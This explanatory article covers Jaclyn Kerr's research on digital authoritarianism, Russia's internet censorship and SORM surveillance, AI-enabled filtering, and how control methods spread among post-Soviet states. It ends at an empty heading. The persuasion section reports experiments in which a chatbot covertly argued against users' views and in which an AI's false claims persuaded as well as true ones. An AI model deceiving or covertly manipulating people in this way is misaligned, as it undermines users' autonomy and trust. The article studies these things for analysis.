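# Jaclyn Kerr on digital authoritarianism, AI-enabled surveillance and competing models of internet governance

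## Who is Jaclyn Kerr, and how does she explain why governments control the internet differently?

Jaclyn Kerr is a political scientist and former software engineer who studies how non-democratic governments control the internet, above all in Russia and the other states of the former Soviet Union. Such governments' use of digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or repress their populations is known as digital authoritarianism. Many early internet activists doubted that governments could do this. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in 1993, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." By 2010 scholars were arguing over whether the technology would favour liberation or control. Kerr argues that the outcome depends in good part on governments' choices, and in much of her research she tries to explain why seemingly similar governments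 have chosen so differently.

Kerr studied mathematics and Russian at Stanford. According to Brookings' *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, a CV that runs to 2020, she then spent a year in St Petersburg and worked as an engineer at the security company Symantec and at a Comcast subsidiary. Research for her doctorate at Georgetown University took her to the US embassy in Kazakhstan in 2012 and to the New Economic School in Moscow in 2013–14, while the Russian government was tightening its control of the internet. Her 2016 dissertation was about internet regulation and new protest movements. She went on to work on cybersecurity and information conflict at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and then advised the State Department on digital technology policy. According to CISAC's *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, a profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, she is now a professor at the National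 Defense University's College of Information and Cyberspace and a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution. The university belongs to the US Defense Department, but her essays carry a notice that the views are hers and not official policy.

### Why regime type is not enough

In a 2013 working paper, *Authoritarian Management of Cyber-Society in Post-Soviet States*, Kerr asked why growing internet use had coincided with strong protest movements in some authoritarian states but not in others. She argued that a government's internet policy strongly influences how protest develops. But these policies varied widely, even between similar regimes with similar shares of the population online, so they also needed explaining.

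In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, a paper for a Stanford seminar, Kerr (2014) compared two scores for 73 countries. The first was an internet filtering score from 0 to 4, produced by the OpenNet Initiative, a research project that tested which websites governments blocked. The second was the civil liberties rating from the US organisation Freedom House, on which 7 is the most repressive. Governments that repressed more offline did filter more, but the offline score accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in filtering. Heavy filtering appeared almost only where civil liberties were weak, yet many governments with weak civil liberties filtered very little. Kerr concluded that offline repression was necessary for heavy filtering but far from sufficient. She calls the mismatch a "policy asymmetry", in which governments set strict rules for newspapers and street protest but loose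 ones for the web.

Some of that looseness arises because the index counts blocked websites, so a government that controls the internet by other means will score as permissive. Kerr acknowledges this, and those other means are central to her account of Russia and its neighbours.

They make most sense in what political scientists call hybrid regimes. These are governments that hold elections and keep other democratic institutions but prevent those institutions from threatening their rule. Such governments multiplied after the Cold War. Kerr (2018) explains in *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability* that they draw part of their legitimacy, at home and abroad, from passing as democracies, which open mass repression would make harder. So they rely on low-intensity coercion, meaning subtle, targeted or legalistic pressure. For example, bringing a slander case against one editor damages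 a government's reputation less than closing down the newspaper industry. When the internet arrived, these governments had no obvious online counterpart to such methods. China had built a system of permanent filtering, which visibly blocks the same material for everyone.

Kerr calls the counterpart that emerged next-generation controls, a term she takes from the researchers Ronald Deibert and Rafal Rohozinski. These are temporary, legalistic or deniable ways of shaping what people find online, and they don't require a national firewall. During elections in Kyrgyzstan in 2005, Belarus in 2006 and Russia in 2011–12, government supporters flooded opposition and news sites with traffic until they went down, and the outages could pass for technical faults. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Russia required some websites to register as mass media, which brought them under heavier regulation. After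 police crushed an oil workers' strike in the Kazakh town of Zhanaozen in December 2011, the authorities cut local networks for a time, detained bloggers, and sent friendlier bloggers on tours to publish a different version of events.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

Kerr explains the choice between these methods as a trade-off, the digital dictator's dilemma. The phrase is older than her work. Waging Nonviolence's *The political costs of clamping down on the internet* (2011) credits the researcher Christopher Kedzie with coining "dictator's dilemma" in this sense, and Howard, Agarwal and Hussain (2011), in *The Dictators’ Digital Dilemma*, applied the idea to 606 incidents in 99 countries in which a government disconnected networks or blocked large amounts of traffic. (Economists use the same name for a different problem, which Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really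 a dictator’s dilemma?*, trace to Ronald Wintrobe: repression hides discontent from the ruler as well as from everyone else, and so may leave him less secure.)

In Kerr's account, governments weigh the dangers of leaving the internet alone against the harm that restricting it could do them. An open internet lets people discover that others share their grievances and brings news to audiences that state television does not serve. Organisers can call a protest faster and change its location at short notice, and opposition groups become easier to build and hold together. But a government that blocks and throttles may stunt its technology sector, put off foreign investors and lose some of the gains from the world economy. It may also damage its reputation abroad and lose support at home if many people already use what it takes away.

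Earlier writers accepted much of this but drew opposite conclusions. Some thought Singapore and China had shown everyone how to combine control with growth, while others expected the costs to make the harshest policies fail. Kerr objects that both camps looked for one answer, when the balance of costs and benefits differs from state to state and changes over time.

A hybrid regime risks more damage to its reputation by filtering than a closed dictatorship that makes no pretence of free speech. A large, developed country has more digital business at risk, but Kerr thinks restriction often harms it less, because foreign companies are reluctant to leave a big market and domestic firms can replace those that do. China had Weibo in place of Twitter, and Russia had Yandex and VKontakte in place of Google and Facebook. Small states have no such substitutes. They may also lack the engineers and money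 for precise filtering, and end up with crude equipment that blocks a whole platform to remove one page. Any government meets less resistance if it says it is blocking pornography or terrorist recruitment than if it admits to blocking its critics.

Kerr lists six domestic factors of this kind. Even if each could only be high or low, they would give 64 types of state, so she keeps the three she expects to matter most: the type of regime, the share of people online, and recent protest. From these she predicts that as more people go online, closed authoritarian governments will filter more, because an open web looks more dangerous to them when more citizens use it, while democracies will filter less. She expects hybrid regimes to prefer next-generation controls until a large protest movement convinces them that such controls have failed. She also expects protest to push every kind of regime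 towards restriction.

The data support part of this. Among the 30 countries that Freedom House rated "not free", each additional ten percentage points of the population online was associated with roughly a quarter of a point more filtering on the OpenNet scale. Among 20 "free" countries, filtering fell as internet use rose. Kerr found no significant relationship among the 23 "partly free" countries, her rough stand-in for hybrid regimes. The evidence is weak because internet use explained only about a tenth of the variation among the "not free" countries, and the data compare different countries at about the same time rather than tracking one government's policy over time. Kerr had no global data set on the effect of protest, so she turned to individual cases, of which Russia is the most detailed.

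### Russia's change of course

Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012, had a presidential Twitter account and toured Silicon Valley in 2010. His government wanted a technology industry and still cared about looking democratic. Political argument and critical blogging flourished online. Supporters of the government harassed opponents and attacked their sites, but the state did little or no filtering. In terms of the dilemma, restricting the internet would have hurt both of the government's aims, and the threat seemed small.

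In the winter of 2011–12 mass protests broke out around Russia's parliamentary and presidential elections, and the anti-corruption blogger Alexei Navalny became one of their best-known figures. In July 2012 Vladimir Putin, again president, signed an amendment creating a national blacklist of websites that every internet provider had to block. Its stated purpose was to protect children from pages promoting drugs, suicide and paedophilia. In the two weeks after it took effect on 1 November, the authorities banned more than 180 sites, including Lurkmore, a satirical encyclopedia with pages that made fun of Putin. In April 2014 Putin called the internet a "CIA project". By October the authorities had blocked Navalny's blog and leading independent news sites, and other outlets had new editors loyal to the government.

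The order of events fits Kerr's model. The threat rose sharply, and a government that had tolerated an open internet for the sake of growth stopped doing so. But Putin returned to the presidency in the same months as the protests, and Russia seized Crimea just before the remark about the CIA. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from this one case how much of the crackdown was due to protest. Kerr's own view in 2014 was that a visible turn to harsh filtering usually accompanies a wider move from hybrid to closed authoritarian rule, which makes it hard to separate internet policy from everything else a government is doing.

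### Why the balance tipped in the 2010s

In *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, an essay for the journal Global Policy, Kerr (2023) describes a decade in which digital freedom declined across the world, not only in Russia. She attributes the decline to changes in both governments' reasons for restricting the internet and their reasons for leaving it open.

After Iran's Green Movement of 2009, the Arab Spring and Russia's own protests, many rulers who had seen the internet as a source of growth came to see it as a threat to their survival. Kerr's argument requires only that rulers believed social media caused those uprisings, whether or not it did.

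Meanwhile, restricting the internet became easier. Governments that lacked know-how learned from others, and companies sold censorship and surveillance systems at prices poorer states could afford. Restrictions also did less damage to a government's reputation, because democracies no longer agreed on what internet freedom required. Kerr predicted in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, that the more democracies quarrelled over the norm, the harder it would be to enforce. And once many governments restrict the internet, each new one attracts less attention. Newer technologies such as facial recognition also change what governments can do.

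As a result, in Kerr's view, governments, "whether authoritarian, democratic, or of some hybrid regime form", are learning to do online what they already did offline, and the old gap between the two is closing. On this account, the Russian web was free in 2010 because the state had not yet brought the internet under the rules it applied to television. She adds that as digital technology spreads into everything, internet policy becomes part of how a regime governs altogether rather than a separate field. The claim is plausible for Russia and fits the diverging trends in her 2014 figures, but it is weaker as a forecast for hybrid regimes, where the offline rules may be changing too. In 2014 Kerr left open whether such states would close down, open up or keep to a middle way of their own.

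### Kerr's case against her own model

Kerr is also one of the model's critics. The model treats a government as a single rational dictator who weighs advantages and disadvantages with nearly perfect information. Kerr argued in 2018 that, in practice, many agencies and private actors take part in internet control, some practices develop through imitation without a central decision, and the officials who do decide are often guessing. The model also reduces the choice to how much to restrict, although governments often differ more in how they restrict. Two states might be equally repressive, one using a firewall and the other its courts.

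Her most serious criticism of the model is that it treats each state in isolation, though governments copy, help and pressure one another. In 2014 she named regional influence as a factor but was unsure how much it could predict beyond what domestic conditions already explained. But four years later she wrote that the specific policies a government tries depend at least as much on the tools it knows of and can afford, and on what comparable states are doing. Independent work by Sebastian Hellmeier also points to influences from outside the state. In a 2016 article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Internet Filtering in Authoritarian Regimes* (2017), he argues that conflict in bordering countries helps explain how much autocracies filter, along with regime type and economic conditions.

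*Corrupting the Cyber-Commons*, by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky, raises a further difficulty for the dilemma, which treats an open internet as a danger that rulers accept in return for economic growth. Gunitsky points out that rulers can also use social media directly to stay in power, by rallying their supporters, framing public debate, coordinating elites and finding out with little effort what people really think. This last use complicates the trade-off. Kerr counts it as a threat that citizens learn of one another's grievances online, but the ruler can read the same posts and may therefore prefer to leave the site running. A scale that runs only from open to restricted can't account for that choice, but Kerr's category of next-generation controls can, since it includes surveillance and paid commentary.

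Kerr nevertheless keeps the model as a "useful fiction". Outsiders seldom learn how an authoritarian government reached a decision, so a list of the pressures it faced is often their best evidence. The model also helps readers avoid a simplistic division of the world into free democracies and censoring dictatorships, and it draws attention to drawbacks of a policy that foreign governments might be able to increase. However, with enough factors included, almost any policy can look sensible after the fact. Kerr's 2014 predictions are more valuable than such hindsight because they could have proved wrong. Her data could not settle whether they were right about hybrid regimes, the cases that interest her most.

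## How does she expect AI to change authoritarian control, and has it?

Kerr gave a fuller account of Russia, the case she knew best, in *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance* (2018). She argued that Russia had developed its own way of controlling the internet, which many governments would find easier to copy than China's. In the closing pages of the report, which became a book chapter in 2019, she asked how AI might change the Russian model.

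### The Russian model in 2018

According to Kerr, the Russian government let most material through and concentrated on shaping how people interpreted it, unlike China, which has a permanent filter, the Great Firewall. Russia used its 2012 blacklist sparingly, usually blocking a few examples of each kind of banned content.

Russia relied heavily on vague laws. Legislation passed in 2014 required any blogger with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow the rules for news media, and required encrypted services to give the government access. The authorities almost never enforced such laws systematically, but writers and companies had reason to be careful because the state could use the laws against any of them when it chose. It could also watch them through SORM, the system of laws and equipment that gives the security services access to communications, though Kerr notes that outsiders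 could not always tell what the services did with the data.

The government and its allies also produced a great deal of content. Pro-government bloggers, video-makers, youth groups and automated accounts promoted the official line, distracted people from critical discussions, or spread so many rival explanations of an event that the truth was hard to identify. Kerr gives the example of the rival explanations for the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Hackers also leaked compromising material about opponents, and it was difficult to prove who had directed them, as with the earlier attacks on websites.

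The pressure on companies was less visible. Pavel Durov, the founder of Russia's most popular social network, VKontakte, said he had refused to hand over users' data or to block pages about Navalny's anti-corruption campaign and the conflict in Ukraine. He lost his post as chief executive and had to sell his shares, which left businessmen close to the Kremlin with a majority of the company. He left the country in April 2014. With Kremlin allies in control, the state had no need to block the network, and officials could pass off the affair as a shareholder dispute.

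Kerr warned against treating all this as a finished design. To her, the model seemed to result as much from disagreements inside the government and failed attempts at stricter censorship as from any wish to look democratic. In 2018, for instance, the authorities tried and failed to block Telegram, the messaging app Durov founded after VKontakte. This matters for her account of AI because a government that censors lightly by choice will probably use new technology differently from one that would censor more if it could.

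### A conditional forecast

In 2018, Kerr thought Russia would probably use AI to improve its existing methods if producing content and censoring a little "continues to prove effective". It would aim propaganda at narrower groups, manipulate emotions more skilfully and make its material more believable, and it would use the same tools at home and abroad. She thought this more likely in Russia than another possibility, that AI would make the Russian model unnecessary. Software that can read posts and work out what they are about might allow a state that has always lacked the means for systematic censorship to censor everything and punish every breach of its laws.

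She based this on existing techniques. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had shown how personal data could guide political advertising. Fabricated video and audio were getting cheaper to make, software was getting better at detecting emotion in text, and in some experiments people could not tell a chatbot from a person. Most commentators stressed how much data the Chinese government had for training such systems, but Kerr pointed out that Russia had plenty too. Besides SORM, it had a 2016 law that required websites to store Russian users' data for three years and let the government see it. She claimed only that this gave Russia material to experiment with.

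Kerr's condition makes the forecast hard to test, because she did not specify how anyone would know that the old approach had stopped working. If the only sign is that the Kremlin gave it up, the forecast can never be proved wrong. The order of events is a better guide. If Russia turned to heavy censorship because AI had made it possible, the guess she rejected was right. If it did so for other reasons and added AI afterwards, her condition had stopped holding before the forecast could come true.

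### Blocking, shutdowns and whitelists

Russia did turn to heavy censorship, and it started without much help from AI. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the authorities blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The state's register of blocked websites grew more than sixfold between late 2021 and 2025, to 1.2 million entries, according to Re: Russia's *Whitelists For Dark Times* (2025). The equipment was largely in place already. A 2019 law had required every telecoms operator to install TSPU, hardware and software that lets the regulator Roskomnadzor filter traffic directly, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026).

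Many users got round the blocks with VPNs, services that encrypt a connection and route it through another server, often abroad. In a Levada Centre survey in early 2025, 36 per cent of respondents said they used one, and the true figure may be higher because the question is sensitive. The number of accounts posting in Russian on Facebook and Instagram fell from 41 million to 18 million by autumn 2022, then stopped falling. When the authorities slowed YouTube in the second half of 2024, its traffic in Russia fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, but its monthly audience fell only from 96 million to 71 million.

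Analysts disagree about where those people went. Re: Russia counts accounts that post and finds that VKontakte, now under Kremlin control, made no lasting gains from the bans, while Telegram grew by about 20 million. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, counts users instead and treats VKontakte as the main beneficiary of the slowing of YouTube. Both could be right if people watch videos on VKontakte but prefer to post elsewhere.

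The government then targeted the tools people used to get around its blocks. By late 2025 Roskomnadzor had blocked more than 250 VPN services. New laws banned advertising VPNs as a way around the blocks and allowed courts to treat VPN use as an aggravating circumstance in a crime. Another new law fined people for deliberately searching for "extremist" material, which in practice often means criticism of the war. Previously, only people who spread such material risked punishment.

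From May 2025 the authorities also switched off mobile internet, region by region. On the Line, a project that collects reports from users, counted 69 disruptions in the first month, 622 in June and about 60 a day in July. Officials cited security, and many Russians assumed the aim was to stop Ukrainian drones from navigating by mobile networks. But of the 230 regional shutdowns from May and June that On the Line and the news site The Insider checked, only 78 coincided with drone strikes. Some regions affected later, on the Pacific coast, were far beyond any drone's range. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) also documents an increase in disruptions since the invasion. Its data set includes only those that researchers can confidently trace to a government decision, so it probably misses some.

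During the shutdowns, a short list of approved sites and services keeps working. These whitelists include government portals, VKontakte, the large Russian marketplaces and Max, a state-backed messenger developed by VKontakte's parent company. By the end of November 2025, 57 regions had used them. A whitelist blocks everything officials have not approved, so the filter does not have to recognise forbidden material as it does in ordinary censorship. Even so, in August 2026 the digital ministry was pursuing whitelisted sites that carried banned content, including adverts for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

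### Where AI has come in

None of those measures requires AI. Governments resort to shutdowns when they can't separate the traffic they fear from the traffic they tolerate, and AI might help them do that. Roskomnadzor has built a machine-learning system to filter internet traffic, at a cost of 2.27 billion rubles, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). The system runs on a Russian-made model and supplements TSPU. The agency has disclosed little else, so outsiders can't tell how well the filter works. Its cost is small compared with the 60 billion rubles that the federal budget sets aside for traffic filtering over the next three years.

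In October 2026 the digital ministry also proposed using AI to detect and block VPNs. *Russia Considers AI-Powered VPN Crackdown as Internet Censorship Deepens* (Oren, 2026) notes that the target was to block up to 95 per cent of them, but that the proposal has reportedly been dropped from the latest draft of the national AI plan. Experts warned that such models would block legitimate traffic by mistake, especially at first. The digital dictator's dilemma applies here because businesses also use VPNs, so every wrongful block has an economic cost.

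AI's effect on street policing is clearer. The Signal (2023) links facial recognition in Russia to the arrests of hundreds of people. At first the police used it to find people who had already taken part in demonstrations. After the invasion they began to intercept people on their way to protest, and later to pick out opponents at any time. Kerr's forecast was about online information and did not cover this use. But facial recognition fits her picture of targeted pressure better than mass censorship does, since most people pass the cameras undisturbed.

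Heavy censorship came before AI, which counts against the idea that AI drove the change. But the best-documented spending on AI has gone into filtering, the use Kerr thought less likely. That comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because a regulator's filtering system appears in budgets and planning documents, while covert propaganda does not.

### Has Russia moved towards the Chinese model?

In 2018 Kerr left open whether Russia would end up with something like China's system. Its aims have since moved that way. OSW describes the goal as a self-contained internet that meets everyday needs while cutting people off from independent information, and calls the model "digital totalitarianism", inspired by China. In October 2026 the digital ministry was discussing whether to send all traffic from foreign domains through TSPU and limit its volume, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development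 Ministry considers limiting foreign internet traffic for Russian users* (2026). The government also has less need to hide its restrictions. One critic told the Kyiv Independent that officials once worried about explaining them to the public but can now answer every complaint by pointing to the war.

Russia's means still differ from China's. Chinese-style control depends on domestic services that people like using, so that most stay inside the system for convenience and only a determined minority look for a way out. Russia imposed its controls on an internet that had grown up open, where people already used foreign platforms every day. It is now trying to force them onto a domestic messaging app, Max. Since September 2025 every phone sold in Russia has come with Max installed, and schools and state bodies have had to move their group chats to it. The authorities have also made WhatsApp and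 Telegram work badly to push people towards Max. Max lacks end-to-end encryption, and its privacy policy allows the company to pass messages to the state. Re: Russia cites figures from Moscow schools showing that 62 per cent of teachers had installed Max, but only 20 per cent of parents and 7 per cent of pupils used it.

The older habits haven't disappeared. The government slowed YouTube without formally banning it, apparently hoping that frustrated viewers would leave. OSW reported in 2026 that propaganda officials feared losing foreign platforms that they used to reach audiences abroad, and Russians too before the September parliamentary elections. The security services wanted to close the same platforms to protect the regime. Kerr thought this kind of internal disagreement had shaped the Russian model. On this evidence, Russia has largely abandoned the light censorship she described but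 has not reproduced China's system. Whitelists and shutdowns are cruder than the Great Firewall and cut off far more harmless sites and services.

### Does AI make autocracies stronger?

Kerr's forecast concerns what one government would do with AI. The political scientist Steven Feldstein argues more broadly that AI shifts the balance in favour of autocrats generally. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2019), he argued that AI was helping to speed up a worldwide return of authoritarianism. The abstract of his *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, from the same year, summarises his reasons. Software can watch far more people than officers can for the same money. It also makes a ruler less dependent on thousands of police, soldiers and informers, who may shirk, refuse orders or change sides. Feldstein also thinks AI works better against challengers from outside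 the regime, such as protest movements, than against rivals within it.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) use China, which should be the best case for this view, to argue the opposite in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They point out that public dissent in China has continued to rise as surveillance has deepened, according to the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests. In 2022, demonstrations against Covid lockdowns grew for months under heavy censorship and ended in open criticism of the national leadership. Cameras and filters make it harder to organise, but they don't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and confiscated land. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues suggest that heavy monitoring may even feed discontent by eroding trust in the institutions that carry it out.

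Feldstein could be right about cost even though protest is rising, because grievances may be growing faster than repression gets cheaper. Carrozza and colleagues also acknowledge that a count of protests leaves out the ones that surveillance prevented. They accept that the technology has made anonymous organising much harder, and that in Xinjiang it supports repression of the Uyghurs on an unprecedented scale. Their evidence is more damaging to his point about loyalty. China's control still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, so even the most advanced surveillance state needs loyal people. Russia also needs police officers to arrest the protesters that facial recognition identifies.

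The PRIO paper concludes that AI helps most when governments are still becoming authoritarian, because it gives them a shortcut to capabilities that China took decades to build. Kerr raised a similar possibility about weak states. Russia doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since it had money, engineers and a powerful security service before it had much AI.

### Can AI make propaganda more persuasive?

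Kerr expected AI to make propaganda more believable and better targeted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, by 8.3. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

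The AI won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly failed to notice the false ones. These results support Kerr's general expectation, but they suggest that AI persuades through volume rather than precise targeting or emotional manipulation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring AI messages to the individual added little to the effect of a single generic message. A state that already mass-produces content without regard for whether it is true may gain more from the volume of AI's output than from tailoring messages to each reader.

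The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A propagandist also has to get people into a conversation first. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of them then had one openly persuasive conversation each. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single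 open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people must sit through an argument probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Neither study tested state propaganda in an autocracy, and the results may not apply there. An authoritarian government can silence the other side, so its claims may go unanswered for years, and it can repeat them on television, in schools and on every approved website. It can also put its own messaging app on every phone. But many Moscow families have avoided Max, and people who distrust an app that much may not believe a chatbot inside it.

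## How do surveillance systems and control methods spread to other countries?

Governments across the former Soviet Union control the internet in similar ways. Kerr tried to explain why in a 2018 article, using the distinction between diffusion and coordination from research on how policies spread between states. In diffusion, officials copy what seems to work in other states, or one government's choice makes the same choice easier or less embarrassing for the next, without any agreement between them. In coordination, governments write rules together, act through a shared organisation or give in to pressure from a stronger state.

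Coordination is easier to see because governments announce it, though they don't always follow through. In December 2010 the head of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, said it had found 2,000 politically harmful websites and was going to shut them down. In September 2012 the leaders of the Commonwealth of Independent States, to which most former Soviet states then belonged, backed a joint cybersecurity centre, but had postponed it by December. Pressure can be blunt, as when Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of a Russian state media group, told Kyrgyz journalists in 2015 that countries "simply disappear" and that there was no guarantee theirs would not.

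Kerr starts from policy clustering, in which many states adopt similar measures within a short time despite their different circumstances. Clustering suggests diffusion, but this is hard to prove because governments with similar problems may also arrive at similar laws separately. Baltic Worlds' *The common space of neo-authoritarianism in post-Soviet Eurasia* also raises this possibility. Kerr therefore looks for something specific, such as a statute or a device, and traces it from the first government that used it to later ones. Her 2014 paper included a statistical analysis of clustering across the world. Her 2018 article instead compares cases, relying largely on reports by journalists and advocacy groups. This method can show how a policy travelled, but it can't measure how much of the similarity among the region's policies is due to copying.

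A government that wants a neighbour's system also needs institutions into which it fits, as well as the money and skilled staff.

### How SORM works

Kerr's most detailed case is SORM, the Russian surveillance system. A 1995 law gave the FSB, the main successor to the Soviet KGB, authority to monitor private communications. The first version of SORM covered telephones. The second, from 1998, added internet traffic, and a third, announced in 2014, added long-term storage of communications.

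Under Russia's SORM surveillance system, internet providers must pay for monitoring equipment and install it on their own networks. A separate cable connects the equipment to a local FSB centre, where officers choose whom to monitor from a control panel. They then receive the data without the provider doing anything further or learning who the target is. According to Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights expressed concern in 2015 that SORM searches leave no log. Without a log, it is almost impossible to investigate whether an officer used the system illegally.

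SORM now covers much more than intercepted calls. The security services must be able to search data including passport and bank details, taxpayer numbers, usernames and locations, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Ministry expands the list of user data* (2026). The latest rules could extend to banks, universities and cloud companies that run their own networks, according to The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for digital spy system SORM*. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned executives of three SORM manufacturers, Citadel, Norsi-Trans and VAS Experts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1708* (2026) justifies the sanctions by alleging that the authorities have used SORM to prosecute Navalny's supporters and protest organisers, and to detain people before they had done anything.

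### From Moscow to its neighbours

SORM spread partly because many of the KGB's regional branches became the security agencies of new states when the Soviet Union broke up, and they often continued to follow Moscow's lead. The FSB inherited only a tenth of the KGB's research budget, so many of its engineers left for private companies but kept their old contacts. Some companies from this private market later sold SORM equipment abroad. Israeli, American and European manufacturers also adapted their products to work with SORM.

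Belarus followed Russia. It passed its own law on "operative investigative activities" in 1999. President Alexander Lukashenko introduced SORM by decree in March 2010, and the state telecoms company, Beltelecom, installed it on the country's largest broadband network in April 2012. Much of the equipment came from the Russian firm Digiton. A 2022 decree required online platforms to store users' data and give the authorities direct access, eight years after Russia had ordered social networks to install SORM equipment. Kerr looks for this kind of sequence. It is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether Lukashenko copied Russia by choice or under pressure.

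Kyrgyzstan's security service published a draft regulation modelled on SORM in August 2012. A parliamentary committee then compared suppliers and found that Russian equipment would cost about a third as much as the equivalent from Verint, a US-Israeli company. Because the draft came before this comparison, price helps explain whose equipment Kyrgyzstan bought, but not why it wanted this kind of system. According to Recorded Future, at least eleven Kyrgyz state agencies, including the customs service, can now use the system. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan instead built their monitoring centres with help from the Israeli offices of Verint and NICE Systems.

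Kerr counts nine states that copied parts of Russia's legal, technical and institutional approach. These are all the other former Soviet states except Armenia, Georgia and the three Baltic countries. The count includes partial and failed attempts, and only Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had sophisticated systems. Her example for Moldova is a police computer-crime unit named Department K after its Russian counterpart. Azerbaijan tried and failed to set up SORM-type internet surveillance in the 2000s, so it sent security officers to internet providers and cafés to get the information in person. Ukraine had one of the fullest systems but was withdrawing from the CIS by 2018, so sharing Russia's surveillance methods did not keep it politically close to Moscow.

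### Is Russia's approach easier to copy than China's?

Kerr thought the Russian model would spread more easily because many governments lack the technology for systematic censorship or could not get away with it politically. Polyakova and Meserole (2019) agree, describing the model as cheaper, improvised and likely to transfer more easily to most countries.

SORM fits this claim poorly because it requires equipment on every network and people who can operate it, as Azerbaijan discovered. The cheap parts of the Russian model are its vague laws, paid commentators and private pressure on company owners. A government can imitate these without buying equipment, which also makes them harder for researchers to trace.

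Weber predicts the opposite in *Why China's Internet Censorship Model Will Prevail Over Russia's*. He argues that autocrats want to filter as much as possible and need a supplier who can sell and maintain the equipment, and that China does better on both counts. He points to Chinese equipment or advisers in Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Zambia and Ethiopia, and notes that Huawei and ZTE helped build Russia's own controls. Both Weber and Kerr could be right, because he is asking whose products governments will buy and she is asking which methods they can manage.

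Weber also thought that countries beyond the former Soviet Union were reluctant to buy from Russia. Recorded Future has since found eight Russian SORM suppliers exporting to six countries, including Cuba and Nicaragua. A Nicaraguan internet provider said it bought SORM-compatible equipment partly because it was good value, came with support in Russian and was made by a Russian manufacturer it wanted to back. However, the evidence is weaker for Latin America than for the former Soviet states. Neither Cuban nor Nicaraguan law mentions SORM, and much of the research relies on customer lists and news reports, which may record a sale but not how the buyer uses the product.

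### What comparisons of laws have found

Laws are easy to copy, and researchers can check for copying by comparing texts. *Authoritarian legal harmonization in the post-Soviet space* (Lemon and Antonov, 2020) used document-comparison software on 34 laws and decrees from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The laws concerned protest, civil society and political participation, not the internet. The governments had adopted similar legislation in all three fields, and Russia usually acted first. Laws on extremism, terrorism and "operational searches", the type of law SORM is based on, converged most.

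This supports Kerr's account but also complicates it. The closest matches to Russian law were in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the two poorest states in the region, which depend on Russia economically, politically and for security. Lemon and Antonov also point to an assembly of CIS parliaments whose job is to harmonise members' laws. Some of what looks like voluntary imitation may therefore be coordination, or a weaker government's attempt to stay on good terms with a stronger one.

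Researchers disagree more about the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security group that includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and several Central Asian states. Harnisch (2020) argues in *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy* that scholars have exaggerated how united autocracies are and how successfully they export repressive rules. In his view, governments are less likely to learn from one another when they fear losing their independence to a great power or compete with a neighbour for legitimacy.

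Thomas-Colquhoun (2024), in *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation within Regional Organisations*, compared 100 internet laws from eight SCO members and concluded that the organisation does help them transfer policy. It gives officials a place to meet and a common justification for controls, the fight against the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism. Thomas-Colquhoun considered other explanations, including a shared legal culture. But half of the laws come from Russia and Kazakhstan, where the SCO's influence is difficult to separate from a common Soviet inheritance. The disagreement with Harnisch may be smaller than it looks, because a government can adopt a useful law proposed at a meeting and still resist the country that proposed it.

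Governments also draw on more than one source. AidData's *Innovators and Emulators* describes Azerbaijan as copying both Russia and China, especially in its laws. The European Center for Populism Studies (2025) examined Turkey's own earlier practices and the role of Western companies, alongside Russian and Chinese examples.

### The trade in AI surveillance

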